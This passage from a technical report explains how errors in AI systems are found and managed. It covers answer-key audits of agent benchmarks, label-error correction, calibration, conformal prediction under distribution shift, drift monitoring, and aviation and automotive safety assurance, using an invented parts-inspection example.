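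Auditors don't always agree on what counts as a fault. Cuadron and colleagues mark one answer key as wrong because it has the agent compensate a passenger for a delay without first changing or cancelling the booking. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the successor, tau2-bench, and considers the rule ambiguous about whether the change or cancellation must come first. Cao found seven airline tasks of this kind. Removing them raised GPT-5's score by 4.5 points and those of two other models by less than one point. A later version, tau3-bench, revised all seven tasks but not the policy. Its answers to two tasks that depend on the same unclear rule contradict each other, which rewriting the rule would have prevented.

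Some ambiguity may belong in a test. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines, keeps vague descriptions on the grounds that agents should be able to resolve them. That is reasonable if the grader accepts every defensible answer, but less so if it accepts only one. The audit found at least one benchmark error in 67 of the 81 failed tasks. Yet correcting the errors raised the number of passing tables only from 46 to 66 out of 203, because the agent had also made mistakes in most of those 67 tasks.

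That audit started from failures, as does the automated check in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which gives a model the transcript, policy and answer key of a failed run. This approach can find keys that reject right answers, like one in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) that required a total of 1628 when the remaining flights cost $708, but it misses keys that accept wrong answers. Its corrections therefore tend to raise scores, so an even-handed audit also samples runs that passed.

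### Finding and correcting wrong labels

The most direct way to reduce labeling errors is to have several people label each example independently and take the majority label. If each of five inspectors is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. The gain disappears when the inspectors all make the same mistake. If a photograph is too coarse to show a hairline crack, all five will agree on the wrong answer, and correcting it requires a microscope rather than more inspectors. Northcutt and colleagues found that even unanimous corrections were sometimes wrong.

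Relabelling everything is expensive, so a model can pick out the suspect labels. Confident learning, the method behind the 2021 audit, works as follows:

1. Train the model on part of the data and score the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a score from a model that did not train on it.
2. Count how often examples labelled as one class confidently look like another. These counts yield a matrix that estimates the share of examples with each combination of recorded and true class.
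3. Add up the entries where the two classes differ. The total, multiplied by the number of examples, is the estimated number of errors.
4. Rank the examples by the model's probability for the recorded label minus its highest probability for any other label. Send that number of examples, starting from the lowest, to human reviewers.

If the model gives a part labelled good a 10% chance of being good, the part scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and goes near the top of the reviewers' list. The reviewers are essential because only 51% of the labels flagged in the 2021 audit were wrong. The method flags unusual but correctly labelled examples, such as an aeroplane photographed from its own cockpit, so a company that deleted flagged examples automatically could lose its examples of the rarest defects. If every part with a hairline crack is labelled good, the model will learn to predict that label, and the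 method won't flag those parts.

For database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a checker in which a model runs its own queries to verify the recorded answer step by step, then writes a report for an expert. Because the evidence comes from the database, the checker can expose an error even when the training labels repeat it.

Loss correction leaves the wrong labels in place and adjusts the training instead. The developer estimates an error matrix, for example by having experts relabel a sample. Suppose it shows that inspectors record 10% of defective parts as good and 1% of good parts as defective. The model predicts the true class, and the matrix converts that prediction into the probability of the recorded label:

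p(recorded defective | x) = 0.90 × p(defective | x) + 0.01 × p(good | x).

If the model gives a part an 80% chance of being defective, the formula gives a 72.2% chance that an inspector recorded it as defective. Training compares the 72.2% with the inspector's label, which reduces the penalty for contradicting an inspector who may have been wrong. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses the model's 80% directly.

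The correction, like confident learning, assumes that errors depend only on the true class. It fails if the 10% consists entirely of hairline cracks. Every hairline crack is still labeled "good", and the model fits those labels best by assigning such cracks zero probability of being defects. A poor estimate of the matrix also harms the model, and the experts have few examples of a rare class from which to estimate it.

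### Training on corrupted inputs

To handle input noise, a developer can copy the training photographs, add blur, dead pixels or dimmer light to the copies, and train on both versions with the same labels. Similarly, with tables, the developer can blank out some values and add a column that marks them as missing.

Training on corrupted copies prepares a model only for faults that resemble the simulated ones. Blanking values at random, for example, does not imitate a thermometer that fails in the heat. Too much corruption also creates label noise. If blurring a photograph erases a hairline crack and the copy keeps the label "defective", the model learns to call some ordinary-looking parts defective. When a photograph is too blurred to show whether a part is defective, it is better for the system to reject it and call an inspector.

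### Data quality as a requirement

ETSI defines 18 data-quality metrics, most of them with formulas. They include completeness, accuracy, timeliness, label quality, bias and privacy. Completeness is the share of required values that are present. Label quality is the share of labels that match a gold standard of expert-validated answers. The metrics appear in a technical report that recommends a later standard, so nobody has to comply with them. According to Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, the group behind the report also built an open-source scoring tool.

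ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. One, with 20,631 rows of simulated sensor readings from jet engines, scored 100% for completeness and accuracy. The accuracy score is weak evidence that the readings are correct, because it means only that 192 readings from one sensor all lay within three standard deviations of their average. A sensor that always read five degrees too high would pass the same test. The stability check is more useful because ETSI warns against too little variation as well as too much, and a reading that never changes may come from a stuck sensor.

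The other dataset, 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, marks missing values with a question mark. ETSI counted 4,262 of these and rated the data 99.1% complete. A program that looked only for empty cells would have missed them all. Label quality scored 100%, but ETSI checked only 153 records, all for people with capital gains above $50,000, whose label, "income over $50,000", follows almost automatically. ETSI acknowledges that checking real incomes would need a source such as tax records. It also reports that 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men were high earners, a ratio of 0.36, and treats this as representation bias. The ratio alone can't show whether the data are wrong or correctly record unequal pay.

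A high score therefore means little without the reference answers, the sample and the pass mark. For the test set at Plant B, a requirement with invented limits might read:

> Two inspectors shall label each part independently, with the part in hand, and a third shall settle disagreements. A laboratory shall use a microscope to check 300 randomly chosen parts labelled defective and 6,000 labelled good, and shall find no wrong labels. If two successive photographs are identical, the line shall treat the camera as faulty and send parts to an inspector.

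The two samples differ in size because defects are rare. The 300 parts labelled defective are enough for a 1% limit on wrong labels. Among parts labelled good, the same limit would allow about 100 hidden defects in 10,000 parts, twice as many as Plant B produces. Finding no wrong labels in a sample of 6,000 lowers the limit to 0.05%, or about five hidden defects in 10,000 parts.

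## Can errors be detected while the system is in use?

Test labels describe only past parts. On the production line, nobody knows the right answer for the next part, so any warning has to come from the photograph, the model's output or labels that arrive later. Some warnings concern a single part, while others appear only across many parts.

### Doubt about a single part

A model's answer can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a dark line is a crack or a scratch, more training examples won't settle the matter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when the training data contained few parts of an odd shape. Engineers can separate the two by training several models for the same task and comparing their answers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods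 Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual decomposition, where H is entropy:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement between models.

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose ten models judge a part that is blurred in its image and another that is oddly shaped, and the average probability of a defect is 50% for both, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for each. For the blurred part, every model gives 50%, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the odd part, five models give 99% and five give 1%. Each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits are epistemic. More labelled examples would help with the odd part, while a better camera would help with the blurred one.

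An inspector mainly needs to know how far to trust a stated probability. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, asks that confidence be proportional to error or equal the probability of being right, so that a user can decide whether a prediction is useful. To measure calibration, an engineer groups labelled cases by stated probability and compares the average in each group with what actually happened:

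calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |stated probability − actual frequency|.

The table does this with invented figures for 10,000 parts at Plant A. The system flags every part with a stated defect probability of at least 10%.

| Stated probability | Parts | Average stated | Defective parts | Actual frequency | Share × gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 9,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.04% | 0.05 |
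| 1% to 10% | 516 | 3% | 6 | 1.2% | 0.09 |
| 10% to 50% | 300 | 25% | 40 | 13.3% | 0.35 |
| Over 50% | 184 | 90% | 150 | 81.5% | 0.16 |

The overall calibration error is only 0.65 percentage points because nine in ten parts are obviously good, and they dominate the average. Among the 484 flagged parts, the error is more than 10 points. When defects are rare, calibration error can look good for the same reason accuracy does, so the company should also report it for flagged parts alone.

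Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every part at Plant A a 2% chance of being defective would have a calibration error of zero but couldn't tell defective parts from good ones. Pan and colleagues therefore also ask for discrimination, meaning that the scores separate successes from failures. The model in the table would also lose its calibration at Plant B, where parts in the bottom row would be defective only 52% of the time.

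### Handing doubtful parts to a person

An inspector already rechecks the 484 flagged parts, and the camera misses ten defects per 10,000 parts. If the customer tolerates only five, the engineer can sort labelled parts from most to least doubtful and hand over more of them until the errors among the rest meet that target. Handing over the table's 1% to 10% group sends six of the ten missed defects to the inspector. The system then hands over 1,000 of every 10,000 parts instead of 484, and passes four defects without inspection.

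That calculation assumes an inspector who never errs. The defects that reach the customer are really

4 + 196 × (inspector's miss rate),

because 196 of the 200 defects are now among the parts handed over. An inspector who misses 2% of them lets through about four more, and the total of eight breaks the limit. To stay within five, the inspector can miss no more than one in 196. The four in the formula is uncertain too. A sample with four missed defects is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of about nine, so the company should confirm the new threshold on a larger sample.

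Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a generative system detects gaps in its reasoning and passes the case to a person. A claim that relies on this has to state the handover rate, since a system that handed over every case would make no errors of its own. Handover is also less useful for catching errors when the model is confident but wrong. Doubling the inspector's work removed six misses, but the last four defects are scattered among 9,000 parts that the model rates as almost certainly good, so finding them could mean inspecting nearly every part.

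### Sets of answers with a chosen success rate

Instead of one answer and a probability, a system can return a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the true answer at a rate the user chooses, whatever model produced the scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the common version. With a target of 90% and 1,000 labelled calibration cases that the model didn't train on, it works as follows:

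1. For each calibration case, compute a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Multiply 1,001 by 0.9, which gives 900.9, and round up. The cutoff is the 901st smallest score.
3. For a new photograph, compute 1 minus the probability of each possible label, and return every label for which the result is no higher than the cutoff.

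Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. A photograph rated 55% crack, 30% scratch, 10% dent and 5% good yields the set {crack, scratch}. One rated 97% good yields {good}.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order, so its chance of landing in the first 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model is bad, although the sets it produces will then be large and uninformative.

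The argument requires exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines as the joint distribution of the calibration cases and the new case staying the same when their order changes. Independent photographs from one steady process meet this condition. A slowly fading lamp would violate it, because the latest photographs would differ systematically from the earliest.

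Even when exchangeability holds, 90% is an average over both possible calibration sets and inputs. Any particular calibration set gives a rate somewhat above or below 90%. With 1,000 cases, about 96% of calibration sets lead to a true rate between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). For the average over inputs, Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of prediction sets that always contain the truth for a group making up 90% of people and never for the other 10%.

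The usual remedy is a separate cutoff for each group or class. Setting the cutoff for defects from 1,000 defective parts would require inspecting about 50,000 parts at Plant A. But that cutoff would remain valid at Plant B if only the defect rate differed, because it depends only on how defective parts look.

A company might let the system act on prediction sets with one label and send the rest to an inspector. The 90% rate applies to all sets together, so fewer than 90% of the single-label sets may be right. For example, if 30% of sets have several labels and always include the true one, the overall rate reaches 90% when only 86% of the single-label sets are right.

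### How the guarantee fails under shift

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test of what happens when exchangeability breaks down. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, a study from January, used supply-chain records to predict eight fields, such as an order's payment terms. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July, and tested them on later ones. The target was 90%, and Lee repeated each task with 50 random seeds. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the true answer, fell by anything from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Four of the eight fields show the range:

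| Field | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July 2020 (%) | Coverage after July 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2 | 72.7 |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5 | 21.8 |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8 | 13.7 |

All eight tasks went through the same disruption, so the difference between them came largely from the features their models relied on. The model for shipping conditions depended most on the sales document number, and only about 2% of those numbers occurred in both the training and the test records. The model for sales office depended on the sales organisation, where the overlap was 61%. In the worst tasks, the prediction sets became smaller as coverage collapsed, so anyone who took small sets as a sign of confidence would have trusted the models more as they got worse.

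Lee proposes that engineers compute the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important input before installation, and treat a high share as a warning sign. Across 16 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. The evidence is weaker than that correlation makes it seem, however. Lee derived the 40% warning threshold from the eight supply-chain tasks, and the sales office model exceeded it while losing almost no coverage. On those eight tasks, the correlation was also much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43) than for the boosted decision trees in the main study.

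One way to address the problem is to weight the calibration scores, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) do in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. They give each score the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the same ratio that importance weighting uses in training, and take the cutoff from the weighted scores. If the ratio is unknown, an engineer can train a classifier, without labels, to tell new inputs from calibration inputs, and use c/(1 − c) as the weight, where c is the classifier's probability that an input is new.

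Weighted conformal prediction was tested on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with the test cases sampled so that some input values became more common. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Weighting also makes the cutoff less stable, because a few heavily weighted cases strongly affect it. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. If shiny parts make up 1% of 1,000 calibration photographs and 10% of those at Plant B, the effective number is only about 550.

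Weighting corrects only covariate shift, and only where the old and new inputs overlap. It would probably do little for a model that relies on document numbers, because almost none of the numbers in the new records appear in the old ones.

Another method, adaptive conformal inference, enlarges the prediction sets after one misses the true label and shrinks them after one contains it. In Lee's three worst tasks, it recovered between 48 and 72 percentage points of coverage. However, for one field with 459 possible labels, the sets then contained 74% to 89% of all the labels, making them too large to be of much use. The method also needs the true label soon after each prediction.

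### Inputs unlike the training data

A system could use out-of-distribution detection to identify inputs unlike those it was trained on and refuse to judge them. Most detectors use the classifier itself. Some treat low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Others use the model's internal features to measure how far the input lies from the training examples of the nearest class.

Li and colleagues argue that both approaches measure something other than what the user wants to know. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, so an unfamiliar object may have features that closely match one of those classes. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats largely overlapped, and a distance-based detector scored an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. They also tested 14 models trained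 on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Detectors can also raise false alarms on familiar data. A familiar photograph that shows several objects has more than one reasonable label, so the model's confidence is low and the detector flags it. Detectors could barely separate such photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of about 0.6.

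The obvious repairs help less than one might hope:

- An extra class for "anything else" works when the examples used to train it resemble what turns up later. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice.
- Training the model to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images improved detection on most tests but cost more than 10% of accuracy on altered versions of familiar images.
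- Measuring epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful as the training set grows. The models come to agree with one another, and they can agree on a wrong answer for an object that none of them has seen.

Pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. But even with the largest model tested, any detector that uses the model's features would still have an error of over 5%.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* argues that the model itself must detect unfamiliar inputs if nobody knows what its training set contains. A manufacturer usually knows this and can add checks that don't depend on the classifier. At Plant A, a program can compare the part number with a list of approved types and measure brightness and sharpness directly. These checks catch a wrong part or a dead lamp, but not a new kind of smooth corrosion that the model classifies as clean metal with high confidence. Finding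 that requires someone to inspect parts the system has passed.

### Watching the whole stream

A drift test compares recent data with data from a reference period. With 10,000 photographs, it can reveal many changes that nobody could see in one. For inputs, the test may compare brightness or the model's internal features. For outputs, it may track the share of parts flagged and how often inspectors overrule the system.

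The population stability index, a standard measure in credit scoring, divides the values into ranges and adds up

Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p),

where p is a range's share in the reference period and q its share now. Analysts usually treat a value above 0.1 as significant. When the inspection system moves to Plant B, the share of flagged parts falls from 4.84% to 3.46%, and the index comes to only 0.005. A significance test gives a very different impression. The number of flagged parts in a day's 10,000 normally varies with a standard deviation of about 21, and a fall from 484 to 346 is more than six times that. The index measures the size of a change, while the test measures how unlikely it is to be chance, and neither measures harm.

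Lee's results support this. Three standard drift measures, including a classifier for telling old records from new, detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their rank correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. With more than 70,000 records in each group, such tests will detect almost any difference. Lee also counted a stability index above 0.002 as a detection, which is a fiftieth of the usual limit. A drift alarm is a reason to investigate, but it gives little information about how much performance has suffered.

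Every alarm threshold trades false alarms against delay. Suppose dust on the lens raises the share of good parts that the system flags from 3% to 3.4%, so that the daily count rises from 484 to about 523. If parts are independent, the choice looks like this:

| Alarm when the daily count is off by | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the dust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 22 days | 2 days |
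| 3 standard deviations | 370 days | 8 days |

Running more monitors produces more false alarms. Fifty independent monitors, each with the stricter limit, would together raise one about every eight days, and staff who keep finding nothing soon stop looking. Small, lasting changes are better detected by adding up the daily excess over time. Pan and colleagues suggest building and calibrating a single score before applying a sequential test to it, and choosing the method by how serious false alarms are compared with delayed detection. They also warn that successive cases in a stream are often dependent. For example, parts from the same batch of metal look alike, so real counts vary more than assumed in the table and false alarms are more frequent.

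### Labels that arrive late

Only labels can reveal a change in the correct answers themselves, and they often arrive late. If customers take three months to report a defective part, Plant B will have inspected about 600,000 more parts by the time the first complaints about a new fault come in. Early complaints also tend to concern the worst defects. Comparing months fairly therefore means counting complaints after the same waiting time for each month's production, rather than comparing last month's few complaints with last year's complete record.

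The plant can get labels faster by paying an inspector to examine a random sample. At a defect rate of 0.5%, a weekly sample of 500 parts contains 2.5 defects on average, so it would take more than two years to collect the 299 defects needed to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. The sample is still worth having because it can reveal unexpected kinds of defects.

Testing the system on known cases is much quicker. Pan and colleagues list errors on these sentinel cases among the signals of drift. Each morning, an operator could send 20 marked defective parts past the camera and remove them afterwards. This would show whether flags at Plant B dropped to 346 because there were fewer defects or because the model now misses most of them. A system that still worked would catch about 19 of the 20, while one whose catch rate had fallen to 26% would catch about five. The test doesn't measure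 how well the system catches defects that aren't among the marked parts, so it complements the random sample.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. Average thresholded confidence is one of the simplest. If the model is 97% accurate on familiar, labelled data, the engineer finds the confidence level that 97% of those cases exceed. If 91% of new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy on them is 91%. Another method estimates accuracy from how often several models agree.

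*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models by their true accuracy on the shifted data, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. A method counted as effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
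|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, the remade photograph set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Animals at new camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

These methods work well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies mostly used, but their results vary widely on natural shifts. They did worst on the three datasets that tested a model on its weakest subgroup, and Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause. In one collection of portraits, models learned to associate blond hair with women and then labelled blond men as not blond with high confidence. The failure disappeared when the researchers tested single categories without such a misleading association. Confidence-based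 estimates are thus least dependable when a model relies on such an association, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

A correct ranking doesn't guarantee a correct accuracy estimate. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the estimates were from the true accuracy. Thresholded confidence was off by 0.75 percentage points on ImageNet-V2 but by 42 points on photographs of office objects from a different source. Three other established methods were off by more than 30 points on those photographs. The paper's own method, which uses the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, reduced the error to about 8 points, but the researchers acknowledge that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions. A company can reasonably use such estimates to decide where to send inspectors first, but they are too uncertain to show that a system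 still meets its requirement.

### From alarm to repair

Operators need to plan their response to an alarm before it sounds. Pan and colleagues, writing mainly about AI agents, recommend a response that escalates with the severity of the risk, from extra logging through pauses and human confirmation to isolating the system. For the inspection line, the strongest fallback is to stop automatic sorting and send every part to an inspector, which works only if the plant has enough inspectors. One inspector who can check 1,000 parts a day cannot replace a camera that checks 10,000, so the plant must slow the line or store parts until the fault is found. It also has to deal with parts the system has already passed, which could number 80,000 if detection took eight days. Without a record linking each part to its photograph and software version, the plant cannot tell which ones to recall.

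Diagnosis comes before retraining, because different causes need different repairs:

| Cause | What the plant observes | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dust on the lens | More flags; measured sharpness falls | Clean the lens |
| Fewer defects from the press | Fewer flags; marked parts still caught | Rescale the probabilities |
| New kind of defect | Flags and marked parts normal; defects among passed parts in the sample | Label examples and retrain |
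| Tighter limit on scratches | Photographs unchanged; the customer issues a new drawing | Relabel old photographs and retrain |

Retraining on photographs taken through a dusty lens could make the model worse once the lens is cleaned. Even sensible retraining may fail. When Lee retrained models every quarter, coverage for the shipping conditions field rose by 19 points, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Coverage for another field rose from zero to 2%.

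Reliability engineers organise this work in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Staff record every failure with its severity, the conditions, the software version and the amount of use. Analysts group the records and look for causes. Engineers then make a change and use the same records to check whether failures of that kind became rarer. Pan and colleagues count retraining, a revised policy and stricter limits on what the system may do as repairs, and compare the failure rate before and after each one.

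That last comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose customers return 12 defective parts out of 100,000, the company retrains the model, and customers return six of the next 100,000. Even if the retraining had no effect, an improvement at least this large would happen by chance about 12% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because companies tend to make changes after an unusually bad period, and an ordinary one usually follows. The company should keep counting returns before it concludes that the retraining worked.

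### What an update does to earlier evidence

A repair also changes the system that was tested, so the earlier results may no longer hold. A retrained model may still miss 5% of defects but miss different ones, and it may now miss defects in a type of part that it used to check reliably. This is why medical regulators have rules for model updates and why some readiness frameworks require a changed system to return to an earlier level.

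Engineers also have to recalculate the 901st smallest score, the threshold for handing parts to an inspector and the normal daily count of flags, because these safeguards were tuned to the old model's scores. Even if the new model sorts parts just as well, a handover threshold of 1% may send the inspector twice as many parts if its scores are higher, or far fewer if they are lower.

Old test parts also become less useful once the model has been trained on them. If it then catches a part it once missed, it has learned that part, but this is only weak evidence that it will catch the next crack of the same type. The company should keep such parts to check that old faults haven't returned, and estimate the failure rate using parts the model hasn't been trained on.

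Running the old and new models side by side before the switch reduces the inspection work. If they disagree on 100 of 10,000 parts, an inspector needs to examine only those 100 to learn which model makes fewer errors. The comparison can't reveal defects that both models miss, so it shows whether the new model is better than the old one but not whether it meets the limit.

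## What do aviation and road transport require?

In the invented example, the company and its customer could choose how many missed defects to tolerate. When a model helps drive a car or fly an aircraft, its developers must derive the limit on errors from the harm an error could cause, and an authority or independent assessor may check the derivation.

### From a hazard to a data requirement

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes how to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The method has six stages, each of which adds to the safety case: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

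One of their examples is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They took it from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, and together the two documents lead from the hazard to the training images:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to stop for someone on the crossing |
| Vehicle requirement | The car stops if a pedestrian is crossing |
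| Detector requirement | From 50 metres away, the detector finds everyone on or near the crossing, misses nobody in more than one frame in five, and places each person to within 50 cm |
| Model requirement: performance | Position is right to within 5 pixels, and the model detects anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Model requirement: robustness | Performance holds across the defined range of lighting and for any pose |
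| Data requirement | Images show UK crossings from the height of the car's camera, in varied light and weather, with people of varied age, size and pose, some of them partly hidden; each labelled box contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large |

Gauerhof and colleagues base the early numbers in this chain on a car that travels at 60 km/h and slows by 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably. They put its stopping distance at about 50 metres. Steady braking at that rate would take only 25 metres, which leaves 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for the system to reach a decision. The camera takes 30 images a second, and the next component in the car ignores changes that last a single frame, so an occasional single-frame miss does no harm.

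The 0.93 is harder to justify because Hawkins and colleagues offer it as an illustration and don't derive it from an accepted risk of collision. A model that missed 7% of the people in front of it, independently from frame to frame, would still miss a given person in two or more of five frames about 4% of the time, which would violate the detector requirement. Real misses cluster, because someone behind a parked van stays hidden for many frames. Accuracy is also the wrong measure when most frames are empty, just as it is when defects are rare. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on one measure, and a safer requirement would limit both the miss rate and the number of consecutive misses.

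Five of the data requirements also leave a gap, because they ask for a "sufficient" range of something, such as weather or pedestrians, without giving a number. AMLAS addresses this by requiring developers to explain in writing why their data are sufficient, so that a reviewer can object. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a reviewer might object that a model for predicting kidney failure was trained on patients who were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

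A derivation holds only for one system in one setting. For this reason, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) separates safety claims from claims about reliability or performance. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph usually matters less than reading it as 70 mph, although each counts as one error in a test. A second sensor or an attentive human can also lower the performance the model needs. At Plant A, an inspector who rechecked every part and caught what the camera missed would justify a looser limit for the camera.

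### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aviation starts with fixed limits on how often a system may fail. Engineers grade each way it could fail by the worst likely effect, and the grade determines the limit. The table below lists the usual limits for large passenger aircraft, and its last column applies the zero-failure bound to them.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
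|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |

Testing before an aircraft enters service cannot show that it meets the first two limits. Aviation authorities therefore require software development work that becomes stricter from level D to level A, rather than a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, the main software standard, engineers write detailed requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement, and the engineers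 have to explain it.

Neither requirements tracing nor test coverage works as a check on a neural network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Nobody can trace a requirement to a single weight, because the network's behaviour comes from all its weights together. Coverage is meaningless because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100%. A tester can find and run the line of a conventional program that handles icy runways, but a network's code does not show whether it has learned about them. Such gaps are in the data, so the new aviation guidance focuses on checking the data for them.

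### Aviation guidance at the end of 2026

No authority has finished its rules for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The agency's guidance is further along than its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

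EASA's guidance asks applicants to show that their data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the intended conditions. Applicants must also test the model on independent data, quantify how much worse it might perform on new inputs than in testing, and show that it withstands noise and adverse conditions. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect drift. For now, the agency accepts no learned component at level A or B.

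SAE International and the European body EUROCAE have been writing a joint industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, since 2019. Its first issue also stops at level C, and covers only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and stay fixed afterwards, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft. The standard treats data collection, training and verification as an extra layer between system design and ordinary software work. Developers must also check that the model performs as well on the aircraft's hardware as it did on the computers used to train it. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication slipped from June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of December 31.

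The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles, and the agency decides case by case what evidence it needs. In one case, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision. Collins had to describe the operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was a small part of a larger system.

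The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six properties of the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and data that cover the whole range of valid inputs. Full data coverage is realistic for the altitude tool because the slower conventional algorithm it replaces can supply the right answer for any input an engineer chooses. Such coverage is unrealistic for a camera, since even ten inputs with ten settings each have ten billion combinations, and a photograph has far more than ten inputs.

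Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the joint standard's emphasis on the development process over the resulting model. The concern is well founded, because D'Amour and colleagues found that one training process can produce models that score similarly in tests but behave differently on other data.

The ceiling at level C makes sense given the table above. A fleet can, with difficulty, accumulate 300,000 hours before approval, but not 30 million. Above level C, an applicant would have to rely on an argument that the learning process was sound, and the agencies and the industry committee have not yet agreed on what such an argument must contain.

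### Where and when a car may drive itself

Road vehicles have no equivalent table of limits per hour. Their developers control risk first by restricting the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including road type, area, weather and time of day. The ODD is the part of the operating envelope that concerns the car's surroundings. In Gauerhof and colleagues' example, the ODD is UK roads in daylight and variable weather. They also assume that people cross only at the crossing, which makes the problem easier but would be dangerous to assume on a real street.

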